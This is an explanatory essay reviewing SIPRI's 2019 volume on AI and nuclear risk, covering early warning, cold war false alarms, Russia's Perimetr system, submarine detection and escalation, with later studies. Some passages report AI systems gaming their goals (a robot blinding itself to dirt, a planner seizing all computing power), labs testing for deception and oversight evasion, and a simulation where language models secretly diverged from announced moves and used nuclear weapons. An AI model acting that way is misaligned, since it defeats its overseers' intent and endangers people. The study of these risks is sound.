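# SIPRI's 2019 volume on artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk

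## The volume, its authors and its picture of AI

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, edited by Vincent Boulanin, is a collection of essays on how artificial intelligence (AI) could change relations between nuclear-armed states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, published it in May 2019. Its fifteen chapters, by fourteen authors, were the first major product of a two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. This book, Volume I, gives Euro-Atlantic views. Volumes on East Asia and South Asia followed, on the hypothesis that AI would affect each region differently.

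The project grew out of a gap in diplomacy. Since 2014 governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention that covers only conventional arms. Boulanin (2018), in *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability*, called this a "major blind spot". SIPRI gathered experts in Stockholm on 22–23 May 2018, and most chapters are longer versions of their talks. According to SIPRI's launch notice, *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk*, the book came out ahead of a meeting to prepare the 2020 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

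Part I explains the technology. It opens with a primer on AI by Boulanin, a political scientist at SIPRI. Contributions follow from two engineers, Dimitri Scheftelowitsch of TU Dortmund University and Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Part II covers the past, present and future of AI in nuclear forces. John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research writes about the cold war, and Boulanin writes about the possible uses of newer methods. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative covers the United States, and SIPRI's Petr Topychkanov covers Russia.

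Part III covers stability and risk. Michael Horowitz (University of Pennsylvania), Frank Sauer (Bundeswehr University Munich) and Jean-Marc Rickli (Geneva Centre for Security Policy) each give a general account. Justin Bronk (Royal United Services Institute, London) writes on unmanned combat aircraft, and Shahar Avin (Cambridge) and S. M. Amadae (Helsinki) write on computer security. Anja Kaspersen and Chris King, two UN disarmament officials writing in a personal capacity, discuss policy. Boulanin also wrote the introduction and the conclusion.

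The contributors are academics, think-tank researchers and officials, and both Russian contributors worked at institutions outside Russia. Governments publish little about how they control their nuclear weapons or how they plan to use AI. In his conclusion, Boulanin accepts that discussion of the subject "can only be speculative", and the chapters are best read as informed argument based on little data.

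### Deterrence and its vocabulary

A state deters a nuclear attack by convincing a possible attacker that it would suffer unacceptable damage in return. This works only if the state has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a nuclear attack for it to retaliate.

A hypothetical example shows why small technical changes can matter. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average ten survive, which may be enough to deter an attack. If better sensors raise that chance to 99 per cent, the average falls to one, and missile defences might stop it. The defender now has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons. This is called first-strike instability, and fear of losing the country's leaders can also produce it. Submarines have been the usual remedy because they are hard to find, though several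 of the authors ask whether AI could make them easier to track.

States also protect themselves by acting quickly. Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and computers that detect a missile attack. Nuclear command and control is the chain of people, procedures and communications through which leaders decide on a launch, order it and have it carried out. A state with a launch-on-warning posture fires when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. Topychkanov writes that Soviet planners kept this posture until the end of the cold war because they doubted that their arsenal would survive an American strike. Rickli gives an estimate of about 30 minutes for responding to a nuclear attack, and Stoutland notes that American land-based missiles can be launched within minutes of an order.

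Two other terms recur throughout the book. Entanglement means links between conventional and nuclear forces that allow a conventional conflict to threaten nuclear weapons or their command systems. For example, if both forces share a radar, bombing it in a conventional war also blinds the nuclear force. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it.

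### Two definitions of strategic stability

The book defines strategic stability in two ways. Boulanin treats it as a situation in which countries are confident that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. He took the core of this definition from Podvig (2012) but does not take up Podvig's criticism of the idea. Podvig wrote that almost everyone in nuclear politics supports strategic stability, and that its pursuit had probably for that reason become "the single most serious obstacle on the way toward nuclear disarmament".

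Rickli instead defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces. Zolotarev (2017) recounts in *Strategic Stability Revisited* that Washington and Moscow agreed on a version of the first condition in 1990. Under their notion of stability, neither side had a motive to strike first, because each understood that retaliation was inevitable and the damage would be unacceptable.

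Podvig reports a common belief that nuclear powers will feel no need to enlarge their arsenals if they know their deterrents are secure. If that were always true, any situation that met Boulanin's definition would also largely meet Rickli's. But states also add weapons when nobody threatens the ones they have, or when they fear a threat that may never arrive.

Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead, illustrates the difference. Boulanin cites reports that it has a range of 10 000 kilometres and a speed of 56 knots. At that speed, it would take about four days to travel the full distance. It could wreck a port or a coastal city but could not reach missile silos far inland or hunt submarines on patrol. The United States would therefore keep its ability to retaliate, and Russia would gain one more weapon that is hard to destroy. Poseidon passes Boulanin's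 test because both countries could stay confident in their deterrents.

Poseidon does worse under Rickli's definition, because it adds to Russia's arsenal and gives the United States a reason to buy undersea sensors, defences or a comparable weapon. It may also fail the definition's criterion on first use, since Topychkanov counts it among the capabilities that Russia might need for a more offensive posture with plans for limited nuclear use. Whether a new system counts as "destabilizing" therefore depends on the definition used.

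### What the authors meant by AI

Boulanin uses AI as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve complex problems that previously required human thought. He separates narrow AI, which performs a specific task such as recognizing faces or translating, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed a person's ability to make sense of the world. The book is about narrow AI. Boulanin writes that even the most optimistic researchers admit that AGI will remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. He cites a news item about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a technological "singularity" by 2045, which is weak support for such a broad claim. Horowitz also focuses on narrow AI, for the more modest reason that advances in it were more certain to occur and easier to analyse.

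Machine learning had caused most of the excitement. It means building software that derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. It is hard to define mathematically what distinguishes a picture of a cat from one of a dog, so engineers supply many examples and let an algorithm find statistical patterns that separate them. In deep learning, the dominant method by 2019, layers of simple computing units combine simple concepts, such as corners and contours, into complex ones, such as a person. The method took off after a 2006 paper by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two co-authors, helped by faster chips and abundant data from the internet.

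Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input by responding to its environment. It is a looser idea, and the authors use the term in different ways. Hagström sees no technical difference between automatic and autonomous systems and calls the distinction mainly semantic. Others reserve "autonomous" for machines that choose among courses of action. So a phrase like "autonomy in nuclear forces" can refer to a cold war computer with fixed rules in one chapter and to a learning system in another.

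The contributors largely agree on the technology's faults. Sauer calls machine learning greedy, brittle and opaque. It is greedy because it needs immense amounts of data, and what it learns is only as good as those data. Facial recognition systems that had learned mostly from pictures of light-skinned men, for example, made more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people. It is brittle because it can fail badly on a task that differs slightly from its training. Boulanin cites an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues in which changes too small for the human eye made software mislabel an image completely. He also cites one by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which software identified objects with over 99 per cent confidence in pictures that people could not recognize as anything. Machine learning is opaque because engineers can observe a system's inputs and outputs but struggle to understand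 the computation between them, so they cannot easily foresee how it will treat unfamiliar input.

Scheftelowitsch explains why autonomous systems of any kind are hard to build. Software turns sensor data into a "state", an internal description of the situation. A model predicts what each possible action would do, and an algorithm then picks a sequence of actions that serves the goal. The goal is a function that takes a state and returns either whether the goal has been achieved or a number for how good that state is.

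An AI system can fail at every stage. It can miss the importance of a small detail, such as a ball on a residential road, which fills a tiny part of a camera image but from which a human driver would infer that a child may run out. Other agents with their own aims can make its model wrong, as when trading programs set off one another's sales and crash a market. The system also pursues the goal exactly as its operator wrote it, even where the operator meant something else. For example, one computer player learned to exploit a bug in its video game.

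Hagström considers these difficulties in weapons and finds two obstacles that civilian developers seldom face together. The first concerns predictability. A commander must be able to foresee what a weapon will do, because the laws of war require precaution and discrimination between targets, and because a weapon that misbehaves can kill the wrong people. But an enemy who can foresee the same behaviour can deceive or evade the weapon. Existing systems manage by staying within tight limits. Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, acts on its own once switched on, but its crew first follows elaborate procedures to make sure that nothing nearby could be mistaken for a target. Machine learning makes weapons harder to predict, and established methods of testing and certification do not suit software whose workings nobody can fully explain.

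The second obstacle is a shortage of data. Machine learning has done best where examples are abundant, as with photographs, translated texts or hours of recorded driving. For a new weapon there may be no recordings, and realistic trials may be impractical. Engineers can simulate data, but a simulation contains only what its designers put into it. Nuclear early warning looks like an extreme case, since no country has recorded a nuclear missile attack. Hagström adds that machine learning has proved less useful than explicit modelling where good equations exist, as for the forces on an aircraft.

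The volume's executive summary therefore identifies the main danger as armed forces underestimating or disregarding the limits of the AI they have. It says policymakers should not worry about superintelligent systems that teach themselves to resist human control, or about machines like those in the *Terminator* films. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) took a similar view, describing AI as specialized and far from turning against its creators, while warning that it could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

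This was a reasonable judgement of the products of 2018, and it kept attention on faults that engineers could already demonstrate. But it fits poorly with two examples elsewhere in the book. Scheftelowitsch mentions a system that tries to take over all available computing power to plan a mail route, and Stoutland mentions a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it sees no dirt. Both already present a problem of control, though neither is superintelligent or hostile, because each satisfies its instructions in a way its designers did not want.

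As of late 2026, the volume's most outdated premise is that AI is narrow. A single general-purpose model now writes software, proves theorems, translates and interprets images, and it can work for long stretches as an agent that chooses its own intermediate steps. Whether or not such a model counts as AGI, it doesn't fit Boulanin's division between narrow tools and science fiction. The advice to set aside AI that resists human control is also outdated, because leading laboratories now test their models for deception and for attempts to evade oversight, and their methods for preventing either remain imperfect. Hagström's data problem has eased in part, because a model with broad prior training needs fewer examples of a new task, but there is still no record of a real nuclear attack to check its answers against. Neural networks also remain opaque, since developers can inspect every number inside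 one and often still cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. AI systems still fail unexpectedly, and in one respect these failures may have become more dangerous for a military user, since people have less practice in doubting a system that is usually right.

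## AI in early warning and nuclear command

Computers have helped people watch for nuclear attack since the early cold war. In his chapter on Russia, Topychkanov cites a Soviet general, Ivan Anureev, who described their role in radar systems in the early 1970s. The computers compared many observations to remove random errors, calculated a missile's course and time of arrival, and displayed the result in a form an operator could read. The authors mostly expect machine learning to take over more of this work, but they differ over how that would affect the operators.

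### The case for better warning

Stoutland gives the most concrete example of a benefit. The land-based part of American early warning consists of large radars, whose software must distinguish missiles from aeroplanes, birds and other objects. Machine learning might do this better than existing algorithms, and fewer mistakes would give a president fewer occasions to launch in error. But his evidence for better discrimination is thin. The study he cites compared six machine learning algorithms for classifying birds on radar, and researchers lack the plentiful examples and checkable answers for missile attacks that they have for birds.

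Boulanin writes that AI could also improve the intelligence used to assess a warning. A drone could process its own images and pick out unusual troop movements. Software could search for connections across many kinds of data, and might help predict when an adversary will deploy or use nuclear forces. These uses could help commanders recognize an attack sooner and more reliably, giving them more time to decide. They could also help expose a false alarm, since a report of incoming missiles is less believable if nothing else suggests that the adversary is preparing for war.

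Horowitz accepts part of this case. Algorithms detect changes in a pattern faster than people do, and they don't get tired, angry or distracted during repetitive work. Automated systems could also provide a backup channel for launch orders. He thinks people and machines working together may be the best arrangement, provided training teaches people when to doubt the machine.

Boulanin is more cautious about command and control than about warning. He expects no transformation of command systems in the near term, because they already rely heavily on automation and because machine learning is too unpredictable and opaque for systems in which an error could be catastrophic. He expects smaller gains, such as better protection against cyberattack and jamming, or long-endurance drones that relay messages when satellites fail.

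The first reason is weaker than it looks. Cold War automation mostly moved data and applied fixed rules to it, whereas machine learning would interpret the data, which is a larger step towards making the judgement itself. The second reason has held up better, because neural networks are still hard to explain. Boulanin also observes that traditional rule-based software could automate command further, but that nuclear-armed states seem to agree they should not do this. If so, their restraint is a political choice that a government could reverse without any technical breakthrough.

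### Three false alarms

Borrie draws on three cold war incidents to show what people contributed when warning systems failed.

In November 1979 someone at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, mistakenly loaded a war exercise tape onto a computer, which fed data on a simulated nuclear attack into the live warning system. Operators checked NORAD's radars, which worked independently of that computer, and found that the attack was not real. The American practice of comparing data from separate kinds of sensor is called dual phenomenology. It was expensive, and the Soviet system did not always have it.

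At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, NORAD commanders telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 Soviet missiles on their way. A few minutes later they rang again and raised the number to 2200. Brzezinski prepared to tell Carter, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Then he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Technicians eventually traced the fault to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

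The third incident took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, reported five missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the report. The system was new, an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he had a feeling that something was wrong. The system had in fact misidentified a reflection off clouds as missile plumes.

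The contributors disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Sauer writes that he decided not to report the alert up the chain of command, and that this is widely thought to have prevented a probable nuclear escalation. Horowitz and Topychkanov write that he did report it, but as a malfunction or false alarm. Topychkanov also stresses that Petrov had no authority over a launch, and that Oko was one of several sources of warning. It later became clear that the others did not support the alert.

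According to Topychkanov, Petrov's superiors had other reasons to doubt the alarm, so Sauer's "probable" seems too strong. But Topychkanov also writes that Soviet operators would have had almost no time for separate checks in real combat, and that the risk of a wrong order after a false alarm was high. Petrov was one of several safeguards, and nobody knows how well the others would have worked without him.

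The incidents also show the limits of better radar software. Only the 1983 alarm came from misread sensor data. In 1979 the data looked like a real attack because someone had written them for an exercise, and in 1980 a computer chip failed. A better classifier would probably have prevented one of the three alarms. Software that checked for inconsistencies between sources might have helped with the other two, but only if the sources stayed separate.

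### Keeping warning and response apart

Borrie compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and early warning, the other is everything that happens after a decision to respond, and both are already highly automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people still handle, as far as outsiders know. Borrie argues that "the weights should not touch". He draws on work by Charles Perrow, Scott Sagan and Paul Bracken, who studied how complicated systems fail and warned that parts of a nuclear command system can interact in unforeseen ways, so that a small fault in one part causes a catastrophe in another.

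Optimists argue that if software recognizes an attack sooner, leaders will have longer to decide how to respond. Borrie worries that human judgement could still play a smaller part, even if no government ever hands that decision to a machine. People might lack the time or information to reassess the software's output, or might stop trying. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, argued that missile crews who follow preset launch instructions are part of an automated system. Borrie sees something similar in 1980, when American duty officers mechanically followed procedures to prepare for war, although it arguably should have been clear that something was wrong.

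In 1985 the Soviet Union brought into service a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership or cut its communications. Borrie writes that the purpose was partly to calm a crisis, because leaders who were sure of retaliation would not have to launch on an uncertain warning. The volume's chapters give different names for the system and different accounts of how far it was automated.

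Borrie describes Dead Hand as a semi-automated system. Once leaders had given preliminary permission, it would look for seismic, radiation and air-pressure signs of nuclear explosions, and then check whether its links to the leadership still worked. If those links had failed, it would transfer launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The officers could then launch Perimetr, a set of rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces. Stoutland, by contrast, says Dead Hand would launch nuclear missiles under certain conditions without a human in the loop.

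Topychkanov uses the name Perimetr for the whole system because he finds no support for "Dead Hand" in open Russian sources. He reports that Russia froze the system in 1995, and that the commander of its missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was operational again. In his introduction, Boulanin summarizes this as a decision to reactivate "fully automated" command systems. This is a stronger claim than Topychkanov makes in his chapter, where he maintains that autonomy never replaced the human in the loop. Even Russian specialists disagree about how much of the system ever operated. The book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, edited by Pavel Podvig, holds that only the command rockets did. Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the missile forces, said that the full system worked and that Russia kept upgrading it.

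Topychkanov sets out how Perimetr would reach a launch:

1. A person activates it, or it activates itself when sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack.
2. It sends a yes-or-no query to the General Staff. If the president is alive and reachable, the General Staff passes on the question and returns the answer.
3. If no reply comes, it queries the "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal linked to the command system.
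4. If there is still no reply, it queries the command centres of the missile forces.
5. If nobody answers at all, it starts the retaliation.

Topychkanov adds that authorized people can see every change in the system's status and cancel it at any stage. They therefore have a veto for as long as they can communicate, but the last step needs no one's approval and goes ahead unless someone cancels it. On this account, no human would be in the loop in the situation for which the Soviet Union built Perimetr, when the leaders are dead and communications are cut. Topychkanov in effect concedes this when he writes that the design also allows "fully automated operation".

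He finds it hard to imagine Perimetr activating without a nuclear attack, since the sensors must first confirm one. For an accidental launch, the sensors would have to report an attack that had not happened while the system had also lost contact with every command post. A single severe technical fault or cyberattack might cause both failures, which is the kind of hidden interaction that worried Perrow and Sagan.

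Borrie's version leaves the final step to people, but that may not be much safer. He quotes the journalist David Hoffman, who asked whether officers drilled to follow a checklist would simply do as they had been trained. Neither version involves machine learning, but it could be used at the first step to judge whether the sensor data amounted to an attack. An error there would set off all the later steps.

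### How much an alarm should be believed

Petrov doubted a system he knew was new. Borrie asks whether officers who have grown up with reliable phones and digital assistants would be as sceptical. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why their scepticism matters.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100 000, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 1000 days. Over 100 000 days, or about 274 years, there would be on average one attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. The table also shows the results if false alarms are ten times rarer, or if two fully independent sensors of the original quality must agree on the same day.

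| System | False alarms in 100 000 days | Share of attacks detected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensor | 100 | 99% | about 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 10 | 99% | about 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.1 | 98% | about 91% |

The improved sensor is much better, but about ten of every eleven alarms are still false. Its operators would find this hard to learn from experience. The original sensor gives a false alarm roughly every three years, so officers get used to them. The improved one gives a false alarm about every 27 years, so an officer might serve a whole career without seeing any. When the first alarm came, that officer would never have known the sensor to be wrong.

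Greater trust could cancel the improvement, so better software reduces the danger only if trust grows more slowly than accuracy. If officers believe 1 in 100 false alarms from the original sensor, they make one such mistake in 100 000 days. If they believe 1 in 5 from the improved sensor, they make two in the same period, although it gives far fewer false alarms.

The last row shows why the radar check of 1979 was so valuable. That value depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. If the same AI model interprets the data from both, one flaw can produce two alarms that seem to confirm each other. Requiring a second sensor to confirm an alarm also makes the system slightly more likely to miss a real attack, which planners may resist. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a later SIPRI report, observes that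 fear of missing a fast or stealthy attack can push states to adopt AI more widely and quickly.

### Later evidence on people and machines

Horowitz warned in 2019 that automation bias might lead a future Petrov to report a false attack as real. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to machine advice on a military task. They surveyed about 9000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could change their answer.

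People who knew the least and the most about AI followed its advice less often than those in between. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for respondents with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

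This supports Horowitz's view that training can help, but it is only indirect evidence about nuclear warning. The main measure counts every change of answer, so it does not distinguish between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice. The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake. They also made their own judgement before receiving the machine's advice, whereas a warning officer starts from the machine's report. Ten quick rounds also cannot show how years of correct output affect a person's vigilance, which was the danger Horowitz described.

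AI could also act as an adviser in nuclear command, the bar of Borrie's dumb-bell. Su and colleagues note that there have been so few nuclear crises to learn from that developers of such advisers have to rely on large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a researcher at King's College London, had three of these models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

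Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. In 95 per cent of games both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, which is a much lower threshold than use. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something to the opponent.

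The finding most relevant to early warning is that GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. A model that seems restrained in ordinary testing might therefore give very different advice when missiles appear to be minutes away.

Payne's percentages are consistent with only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself, so a single appearance changes a figure by about seven points. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features. The game also had winners and losers, which may have encouraged the models to keep fighting. No people played, so the results cannot show that human leaders would have done better. Newer models have since replaced all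 three. The study gives a reason not to assume that a language model will be a calming influence, but its results cannot establish how often one would recommend a nuclear strike in reality.

### Pledges of human control

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement the same year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either joint statement.

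Agreement at the United Nations has been harder to reach. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States, Russia and other states voted against it. A resolution on autonomous weapons drew broader support, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. However, talks on these weapons in November 2026 ended with a plan to develop regulations by 2028 but no firm commitment to limits, after Russia opposed a stronger text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

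Su and colleagues find broad agreement that people should control nuclear decisions, but little agreement on what this means. Some governments may mean a human "in the loop", whose approval the system needs before it acts, and others a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. As Topychkanov describes it, Perimetr would have a human on the loop as long as its commanders could be reached, but not a human in the loop. States also define nuclear command differently. The American definition includes situational awareness, planning and decision-making, while the Chinese term refers mainly to software for technical command systems.

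The pledges vary in the same way. The American pledge covers actions that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons, and so appears to extend to early warning, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. The narrower wording would allow software to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

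## First-strike stability and escalation

Even with a person in charge of the launch order, leaders might give it early because they expect to lose their missiles, or because they are losing a conventional war too fast to recover. The volume's essays differ on how far AI strengthens each reason.

### Finding missile submarines

Boulanin concludes that machine learning and autonomy will not revolutionize nuclear strategy, for three reasons. The technology is too unreliable and too easy to deceive. Even if engineers soon fixed these problems, the technology might not threaten another state's second-strike capability without major progress in sensors and power supplies. Opponents could also corrupt the data a system learns from, feed its sensors false signals or jam its communications.

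Rickli is less confident. He argues that deterrence became stable only when states put nuclear missiles on submarines, and that AI might make those submarines vulnerable by combining data from many kinds of sensor and guiding underwater drones that chase them. He concedes that the technology is not mature, so he and Boulanin disagree mainly about the future and what states will believe in the meantime.

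Unreliability matters less in a search than in a weapon. A navy can tolerate software that sometimes mistakes a whale for a submarine, since each mistake only wastes a search. But because one missed submarine could destroy the attacker's cities, a leader planning a disarming strike needs near certainty, which makes the quality of the sensors the central issue.

The volume cites two sides of an argument about whether drones threaten Britain's missile submarines. Hambling (2016), in *The Inescapable Net*, predicted that over the next decade swarms of cheap drones with sophisticated sensors would be highly disruptive to naval operations that depend on stealth. Gates (2016), in *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?*, countered that few of the sensors on such drones could detect a deeply submerged submarine. (An SSBN is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles.)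 Boulanin adds two more arguments from Gates's side, that the sensors have a short range and that missile submarines patrol such vast areas that even a large number of drones would have a negligible chance of finding one. Drones could still form a barrier at choke points or outside an enemy's ports.

Several authors mention Sea Hunter, an American prototype of an autonomous ship. Sauer wrote that its ability to detect and pursue missile submarines could limit other countries' second-strike capabilities, while Boulanin judged it too immature to be a credible threat. By February 2019 it had sailed to Hawaii and back autonomously, which showed that it could navigate and endure a long voyage, but not that it could find a quiet submarine in the open ocean.

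Recent research mostly supports Gates. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. The one real improvement he found was the use of AI to process signals from passive sonar (sonar that listens without emitting sound), which he considers incremental. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also finds that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent.

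Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* why better software is not enough to find and track submarines. More sensitive detectors also give more false alarms, and the ocean's background noise keeps changing. Submarines have become so quiet that the range of passive sonar appears to be shrinking despite better processing, and nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew hears the other. A hunter would also have to identify and track several submarines at once throughout a long crisis, while the other side used jamming and decoys.

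Geography also helps protect missile submarines. American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, in "bastions" that their own ships, aircraft and mines protect. New sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain there than in distant seas, so Stefanick expects them to protect missile submarines more than they expose them over the next 20 years.

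Some researchers still expect submarines to become easier to find. In *Transparent Oceans?*, a report from the Australian National University, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned that hiding from future sensors might prove impossible. Quadir (2025), writing for City St George's, University of London, says that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are eroding the submarine's advantage. According to Asia Times, the researcher David Stupples forecasts that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, much as the skies did with radar.

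Governments are trying to improve their ability to detect submarines. Schuler (2026), in *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*, reports that Britain is spending £90 million on "Atlantic Net", a system of underwater drones, sensors and AI for tracking Russian submarines. The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar during a large Pacific exercise in 2026, according to Peck (2026) in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a Chinese plan for five layers of sensors from the seabed to space.

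Underwater drones are proving harder to build than planned. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that the US Navy's large Orca drone is around five years late and that Manta Ray, another American design, is about a decade from operational use.

None of this shows that anyone can track missile submarines on patrol, though a navy that could would keep it secret. Boulanin's judgement has held up so far. Forecasts that cover decades are less certain, because AI could speed up research into new sensors as well as improve the processing of data from existing ones.

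### How many submarines an attacker must find

To prevent retaliation by a country's missile submarines at sea, an attacker would have to find all of them. Suppose there are four, and the attacker has a 0.5 probability of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. If the probability for each submarine rises to 0.9, the chance of finding all four rises to 66 per cent, which still leaves about one chance in three that at least one escapes and can retaliate.

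Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if finding one boat does not make finding the others more likely. A sensor breakthrough would violate that assumption because the attacker would use the same technology against every boat. Suppose a new sensor has a 50 per cent chance of working, and reveals every submarine if it works and none if it fails. The chance of finding any particular boat is still 50 per cent, but the chance of finding all four rises from 6 per cent to 50, so four boats give no more protection than one.

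A state with one boat at sea is in that position even without a breakthrough. Britain has four missile submarines but may have only one on patrol, and Stefanick writes that planners must assume satellites can detect submarines in port. An attacker with a 0.9 probability of finding the boat on patrol therefore has the same probability of locating the whole force.

### Mobile missiles and mistaken beliefs

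Missiles on trucks may become vulnerable sooner than missiles on submarines. The online essay *AI and ISR* argues that truck-mounted missiles have been safe partly because human analysts had too much open ground and too much raw sensor data to search. Machine learning can relieve a shortage of analysts, but it can do less underwater, where sensors often pick up too little to analyse. Sauer also expects that drone swarms might one day help search for dispersed launchers. Even after a launcher is found, however, it may move before a weapon arrives.

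Rickli sees states' beliefs about each other's AI as the biggest current problem. A government that wrongly thinks a rival can find its submarines may change its nuclear posture in response. Such mistakes are easy to make because much of the capability is software, which outsiders cannot count or inspect as they can missiles.

Asia Times cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, on Chinese articles claiming that a new detection system would cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. The analysts caution that this would require many layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the target submarines. Even if the figure were accurate, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one of four submarines survived, assuming the searches were independent. But the claim could still cause alarm, and a worried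 government might base its plans on the 5 per cent figure.

Rickli wants nuclear powers to communicate clearly and accurately about their AI. This may help counter exaggerated claims, but it does little to reassure a suspicious rival, because a government that could find its rival's submarines would have a strong reason to deny it.

### War at machine speed

Horowitz argues that conventional uses of AI may raise the risk of nuclear escalation more than any use in nuclear forces. Autonomous systems can act faster than systems that wait for people, so a country fighting an opponent that has them could lose a conventional war "at machine speed", perhaps before its leaders could respond. A weaker nuclear power that feared this might authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons early in a war, or adopt launch on warning. Either step makes an accident or a misjudgement more dangerous.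 In the worst case, which Horowitz thinks unlikely, the weaker country attacks first with nuclear weapons.

He adds that speed causes this instability, not autonomy itself, and that hypersonic weapons could have the same effect. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore remove only one source of the danger.

Faster decisions do not always shorten wars, because armies still have to move troops, fuel and ammunition. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones, but the war that began in 2022 was still going on three years later. Horowitz's argument is more convincing for a short campaign of strikes on headquarters, radars and missile bases, where minutes could matter.

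Sauer describes an escalation that nobody intends. Each side wants to find and attack targets before its opponent does, so when one side automates, the other is under pressure to do the same. When their systems meet in battle, they may react to each other in untested ways and too fast for people to intervene. The resulting clash would at first be conventional.

Entanglement could turn a conventional conflict nuclear if the victim mistook the loss of a satellite or radar that serves both conventional and nuclear forces for the start of a nuclear attack. Sauer notes that in 2018 the United States said it might answer significant non-nuclear strategic attacks with nuclear weapons, a position Russia had held for some time.

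Submarine warfare could produce this kind of entanglement even if the oceans do not become transparent. In a conventional war, navies hunt attack submarines to protect their ships. Finabel (2026), a European military research body, notes that passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones. A navy might therefore accidentally sink part of an enemy's nuclear deterrent, or the enemy might mistake an ordinary hunt for a campaign against that deterrent.

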